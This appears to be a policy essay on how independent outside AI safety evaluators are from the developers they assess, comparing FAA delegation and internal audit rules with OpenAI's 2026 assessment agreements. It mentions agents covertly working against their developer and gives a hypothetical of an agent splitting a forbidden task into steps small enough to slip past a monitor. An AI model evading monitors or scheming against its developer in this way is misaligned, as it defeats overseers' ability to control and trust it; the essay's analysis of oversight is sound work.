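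Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Congress responded in 2020 with a law covering manufacturers' employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf. The law requires the FAA to approve each new employee in this role and protects their right to speak to the FAA directly. It also makes it illegal for supervisors to interfere with their work, including by threatening them, harassing them or giving them other duties that conflict with certification. A similar ban on conflicting duties would be useful in AI, where a shared safety team could easily be made responsible for meeting a launch date.

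The same law set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 with 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised how it managed these employees and had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But some opportunities remained, particularly in setting salaries and ranking people for furloughs (temporary layoffs). This finding doesn't establish how often managers retaliated, though the possibility alone can intimidate employees.

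Two days after the panel reported, the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan that would fix its quality problems and take the panel's findings into account. The FAA was also responding to an accident that January, when a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, so it's hard to say how much the report achieved by itself.

The FAA has also varied how much it delegates to Boeing. It took over issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing to issue some of them again, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. Alternating makes it possible to compare how strict the two are, as with the bank examiners who take turns.

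Two affiliated AI companies could copy this by alternating model releases between an outside evaluator and their shared team. With only a few major releases a year, each quite different from the last, they might take years to notice a difference. Having both teams test the same release would cost more but reveal any difference much sooner.

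## Reporting lines and control over findings

A person's reporting line determines who receives their findings and who decides their pay, tasks and dismissal. It can run to two organisations. The Boeing employees who certify aircraft report their technical decisions to the FAA, but Boeing sets their pay. AI evaluators are often in a similar position. For example, METR employs and pays its researchers, but when they work at OpenAI, OpenAI decides which files they can open.

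It helps to ask separately who holds each of these powers:

- appointing the people who do the assessment
- paying them
- deciding what they examine
- dismissing them or ending their access
- receiving their findings
- approving what they publish

An evaluator can be independent of the developer in some respects but not others. A developer that gives up one power can also use another to compensate. For example, a developer with no say over the text of a report can still avoid embarrassment by letting the evaluators examine only its best-run system.

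### How internal auditors split their reporting line

Internal auditors work for the company whose accounts and controls they check, so they can't be independent in the way outside auditors are. Their profession therefore splits the reporting line. Under the standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the head of internal audit reports to the board on the substance of the work and to management on administration, such as expenses, office space and leave. The board approves the audit plan, hears the findings (without managers in the room if necessary), and has to authorise the head's appointment or removal.

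Events at the American telecoms company WorldCom in 2002 show why the split matters. Cynthia Cooper, its head of internal audit, answered to the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, on most day-to-day matters but could also go to the board's audit committee. Her team, which had mostly looked for savings in the company's operations, turned to the accounts and began to find billions of dollars of ordinary costs recorded as investments. Sullivan asked her to postpone the work. She went to the committee's chairman instead, and within weeks WorldCom admitted to misreporting $3.8 billion. The route to the board worked only because Cooper was willing to defy Sullivan, who had influence over her budget and career.

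An AI developer could treat its head of safety testing in the same way. A board committee would approve the year's tests and any decision to remove the head, and the chief executive would handle the rest. This would protect only the head, since junior testers would still depend on managers for pay and promotion. It would also require a board that is separate from management.

The same division works for outside evaluators. A developer can reasonably handle the administration of an embedded assessment, including laptops, building passes and security checks, as long as it leaves the substance to them.

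### The METR and Redwood investigation

METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in shows that an evaluator can be financially independent of a company and still depend on it for access to evidence. METR did not accept payment from OpenAI for the work, according to CNBC (2026). But OpenAI controlled the evidence and how long the team could spend with it.

The investigation at OpenAI was planned to take two days. Reuters reports that it took six days over three visits, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

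The delay may have been innocent, because OpenAI was still working out what its agents had done, and it agreed to the extra visits. But a team that had accepted the original two days would have based its report on incomplete transcripts, possibly without realising it. Financial auditors reduce this risk by making a client's managers sign a letter stating that they have provided all relevant information. AI evaluators could ask for the same letter and for the right to extend a visit if data arrive late.

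The team had so much material and so few days that it relied heavily on AI agents. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt later described their output as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A developer can unintentionally weaken a report by creating such conditions, even if it doesn't edit the text.

OpenAI had some influence over the report's wording. It redacted nonpublic information, and METR and Redwood edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its feedback. METR and Redwood said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, stood by their findings, and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. Most authors take comments from the people they write about, and some of OpenAI's comments probably corrected mistakes. However, the studies of forensic experts suggest that the effect of a tie to a client is hardest to detect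 in emphasis and tone.

METR and Redwood also disclosed that they had worried about deterring developers from bringing in outside evaluators after serious incidents, and that this concern shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. The public has a stake in this too, because it would learn less if developers responded to one harsh report by investigating the next incident alone. But the concern also matches METR and Redwood's own interests, since they are among the evaluators that developers might stop inviting. Few evaluators would volunteer this, and doing so makes the rest of their account more believable, but readers still can't tell which sentences would have been different without the concern.

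An evaluator can better handle its concern about future access by keeping it separate from the findings. The investigators would write the report without considering future access. Someone else, such as the evaluator's chief executive, could then decide whether to soften anything to protect that access, and would have to record each change. The evaluator would keep the draft from before the developer's comments and let a second evaluator or a committee of the developer's board compare it with the published version.

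METR and Redwood had weaker publication rights in their other project at OpenAI that summer, the test of its monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. According to a Reuters story carried by Channel NewsAsia, the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, as they could in some earlier work, though they expected more transparency in future. Because terms can differ this much for the same evaluators and developer within a few weeks, readers need to know the terms behind each report and can't infer them from an evaluator's reputation for openness.

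### The October dispute over editorial control

Editorial control is the right to decide what a published report says. In September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

Two unnamed people told Reuters, however, that in private negotiations as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

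Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe *all* of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI replied that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

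Neither reply is a complete denial. Anthropic confirmed that it can block reports by new evaluators, who have the least reputation and probably need a first contract most. Newcomers may not know which details are sensitive, but a right to comment would solve that problem. If Anthropic wants approval rights for a trial period, it should at least set an end date for them.

OpenAI's answer seems to conflict with the terms of the summer monitoring test, which barred METR and Redwood from independently disclosing redactions. OpenAI may have regarded that pilot as an exception or changed its practice since. Its answer also depends on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, but almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is nonpublic, so a broad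 definition would give the developer something close to editorial control.

A better clause would limit redaction to specific kinds of information. Suppose an evaluator finds that a monitor missed 30 of 100 attacks because an agent can split a forbidden task into steps too small for the monitor to detect. The developer can justify withholding details of the method until it has repaired the monitor, but it can't justify removing the 30% miss rate, which would help attackers very little and is what the public most needs to know.

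Charnock and colleagues recommend dividing control over the report between the developer and the evaluator. The developer would see the report before publication and have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and indicate whether any redaction was material to its conclusions. The agreement could also require a written reason for each redaction.

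Any agreement that gives a developer time to fix findings before publication should include a deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the seven principles for outside assessments OpenAI published in September include giving developers this time. That is reasonable for a security hole. Researchers who find holes in ordinary software often give the maker 90 days, then publish whether or not the fix is finished. Without such a limit, a developer could delay a report by being slow to make repairs.

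### OpenAI's November agreements

The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November divide these powers differently from one assessor to the next.

Apollo Research's team of six will spend four months testing four claims about models covertly working against their developer: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that it has not occurred during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the team will receive material including relevant code, datasets, and records of training runs that show the models' reasoning and rewards. The team can also question versions of a model saved partway through training.

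Apollo sees far more than an outside tester does, but only for the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, though it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo can talk to, and Apollo can suggest names.

Apollo will publish two reports. According to its announcement, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is a more useful protection than the limit on OpenAI's requests, which would be hard to enforce on its own because a developer that dislikes a finding can usually think of a security reason to withhold the evidence.

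The rule on employees' statements is stricter. Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

There is a fair reason for this rule, since one engineer may misremember an event or know only part of it. The rule does little harm when the event leaves a record. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo can look for the gap in the logs. But if the engineer says that a manager told the team in a meeting to stop looking for faults before a launch, there may be no record, and OpenAI would in effect decide whether the public hears about it. Requesting an attestation could also reveal who had talked. Apollo could reduce that risk by submitting requests in batches, and it could publish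 how many OpenAI declined.

Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI start in early December. Its terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and they are easier to judge beside those of a head of internal audit:

| Power | Head of internal audit | Transluce's team at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint | The board authorises the appointment | Transluce chooses; OpenAI must approve each person |
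| Pay | The company | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment |
| Decide what to examine | The board approves the plan | Both sides agreed the scope; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Dismiss | The board authorises the removal | Transluce employs the team, but OpenAI controls its access |
| Receive findings | The board and management | OpenAI and the Foundation's safety committee; the public gets a redacted version |
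| Approve publication | Findings normally stay inside the company | Transluce, subject to OpenAI's redactions and a ban on results for internal-only models |

Transluce is more independent than an internal auditor in how it is paid and what it publishes, but it has less say over what it examines. Its best safeguard is its commitment to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Every embedded evaluator could make the same commitment with almost no extra effort.

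The ban on publishing results for internal-only models is the most serious restriction. A developer's most capable models are often ones it uses internally but hasn't released. Transluce will test at least one such model, and the safety committee will receive its full findings, but the public will see findings only for models that OpenAI has released.

METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a round of training that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can examine saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and what OpenAI's monitors flagged. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the survey METR had proposed in October.

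According to Mother Jones, Goodfire's terms are the vaguest and do not define the "deep access" Goodfire will have to internal models and systems.

### Whether the access matches Altman's pledge

Altman promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce, one of the assessors, describes its own access as not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Since Transluce has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, this is stronger evidence than an outside critic's opinion. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo considers employee-level access necessary for a truly independent assessment, including access to records that a developer might prefer to hide.

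The outside critic thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as the main job of an embedded evaluator. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who left OpenAI shortly before the agreements, wrote that in his final week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why the auditors were still negotiating when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

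OpenAI defends this as a first phase in a field with no standards. According to Boise State Public Radio, Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

The pledge remains unmet, but the agreements go well beyond what most outside testers had a year earlier. Thezvi himself welcomes them as a first step. A phased start would be easier to defend if OpenAI published dates for the remaining steps. For now, each assessor has to hope that a successful pilot will lead to better access, which gives it one more reason to keep OpenAI happy.

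### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

Evaluators also depend on employees of the developer who are willing to talk to them, and the developer can fire those employees. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang.

Two of them linked their dismissal to their contacts with evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He also said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

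Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang wrote that the dismissals signalled to the remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

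OpenAI rejects this account. In a 9 October statement, quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also cited a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in their open letter. It said the decisions were not about raising safety concerns, that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

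*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Both sides seem to accept that communication with outsiders played some part, but they disagree about whether the three broke the rules and whether that was the real reason they were let go.

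None of this is proven either way. In its October statements, OpenAI didn't specify what information the three mishandled, who received it, or what the further breach of trust was. It isn't clear whether Korbak had written instructions on what he could share with METR, or whether OpenAI has tolerated similar conduct by staff who were less critical of it. The researchers' view of the company's motives is an inference, and they have an interest in how others see their departure. OpenAI has an interest too, and as the employer it holds most of the evidence.

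Later events don't settle the matter. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but in November OpenAI announced METR as one of its four assessors. The effect on other employees is harder to observe. CNBC quotes Balesni as writing that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. This is second-hand, but knowing that OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact, and that he says he never got the reasons in writing, is enough to make staff more cautious even if they don't know who is right.

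An independent review could establish much of what is missing. The Safety and Security Committee, one of the recipients of the researchers' letter, could appoint an outside lawyer to read the investigation file and publish a conclusion that leaves out the confidential details.

Developers should give each employee who deals with evaluators a written list of what they may share, and name someone who can settle unclear cases within a day. A developer should need a board committee's approval to dismiss any of these employees during an assessment or for some months afterwards. Heads of internal audit already have this protection, and an evaluator's main contact at a developer needs it for the same reason.

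### Where unresolved findings should go

If a developer ignores a serious finding, the evaluator may be unable to publish it, because the details could help an attacker or the agreement may forbid it. The evaluator then needs somewhere else to take the problem. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a senior employee responsible for safety be formally accountable for the developer's response, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body. They would later add a route to government for particularly serious concerns that the developer's own governance has failed to address.

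Most findings should go first to a safety officer. This is the fastest route, because the officer knows the systems and can order a repair the same day. But the officer usually reports to the chief executive and may have approved the safeguard in question, so the officer should not be the last person to review a complaint.

A board can overrule the chief executive. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce takes disputes to its contact there, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and it can go to the committee directly if that isn't enough. This right is valuable, particularly because the committee can halt a release. But most of the committee's members also sit on the company's board, and the committee has no visible staff to check the technical claims in a dispute, so evaluators may have to explain the problem in terms that part-time directors can act on within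 days.

A **government body** is the only one of the three outside the developer. In the United States it is also the least developed route, since no federal agency has general power to order a frontier developer to fix a fault. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, which must also accept reports from the public. But its whistleblower protections cover certain employees of developers, and would probably not cover a METR researcher working in a developer's offices. The agreement should therefore state that its confidentiality terms don't prevent an evaluator from going to a competent authority.

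Developers have some reason to be nervous about involving government. ITPro reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. An evaluator's notes could become evidence in a case like that, and a developer that expects this may show evaluators less. Agreements should specify what happens if a court or regulator demands the notes.

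American audit law usefully combines the three routes. An auditor who finds a probable illegal act tells management and makes sure that the audit committee knows. If the act materially affects the accounts and senior managers don't fix it, the auditor reports to the whole board. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor must send the SEC its report to the board within one more business day, whether or not it resigns.

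A rule that puts the first duty to notify the regulator on the company spares the auditor from choosing between loyalty and disclosure. An AI version might give the safety officer 14 days to respond in writing and the board committee another seven. The developer would then have to notify a named authority, and the evaluator would do so if the developer did not. For immediate dangers, such as an agent that can reach outside systems, the deadlines would be hours instead of weeks. The evaluator could also publish the number of findings that went beyond the safety officer, without describing them.

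### Who pays for the assessment

Having the developer pay is the quickest way to fund an assessment, and Anthropic gave this reason for paying Accenture directly. It also gives the developer the clearest way to punish a harsh report. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that evaluators who depend on the big developers for revenue have an incentive to "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. Developers can reduce the problem by committing the money for several years and giving up the right to cancel over findings, but they will still choose whom to hire when that period ends.

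Donors remove that pressure and can provide a lot of money. METR received commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. But donors can lose interest, and some own shares in developers. They also give to the evaluators they admire, so their money may build up one well-known organisation and leave few alternatives. Evaluators can also raise money from private investors. Vals AI, which tests how well models perform industry-specific tasks, raised $40 million in August. Its investors will presumably expect it to find paying customers, and developers are obvious candidates.

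Under the common fund proposed in Tech Policy Press, each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company in 2025 by the proposal's estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would also select the assessors, so developers could not hire a lenient evaluator or drop a strict one. Pollution auditors in Gujarat became more truthful under a similar system, in which plants could no longer choose or pay their auditors.

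The amounts look sufficient. Four companies paying $50 million a year each would raise $200 million, almost 15 times the contributions METR received in 2024. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year including support, that would pay for 400 people. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. The fund would probably run out of qualified people to hire long before it ran out of money, so it should spend part of its early income on training.

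A voluntary pooled fund could still be fragile. If one developer provided a quarter of the money, the fund's managers would worry about upsetting that developer, and developers could agree that they preferred lenient assessors. Contributions should therefore follow a fixed formula for at least three to five years, and contributors should have no vote on assignments. The fund would also need to publish how it chose each assessor and let evaluators report interference without going through the developer.

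A law could make contributions compulsory, but current American proposals focus more on who may assess than on who pays. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, provides for licensed bodies called independent verification organisations. OpenAI supports that provision, and Fathom, which designed the model, helped draft it. California has passed two laws on such bodies, one of which creates a register of AI auditors. Licensing would let a government remove a verifier that approved everything, but if developers can still choose among licensed verifiers, the lenient ones will have an advantage until somebody catches them.

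Pooled funding also leaves the developer in control of its own offices and files. If a fund sent METR to OpenAI, OpenAI could still limit it to two days and an incomplete set of transcripts. The fund could send every developer the same list of requests and publish what each one refused to show its assessors, so that the least cooperative developer would stand out. Forcing that developer to open its files would take a law or a binding contract.
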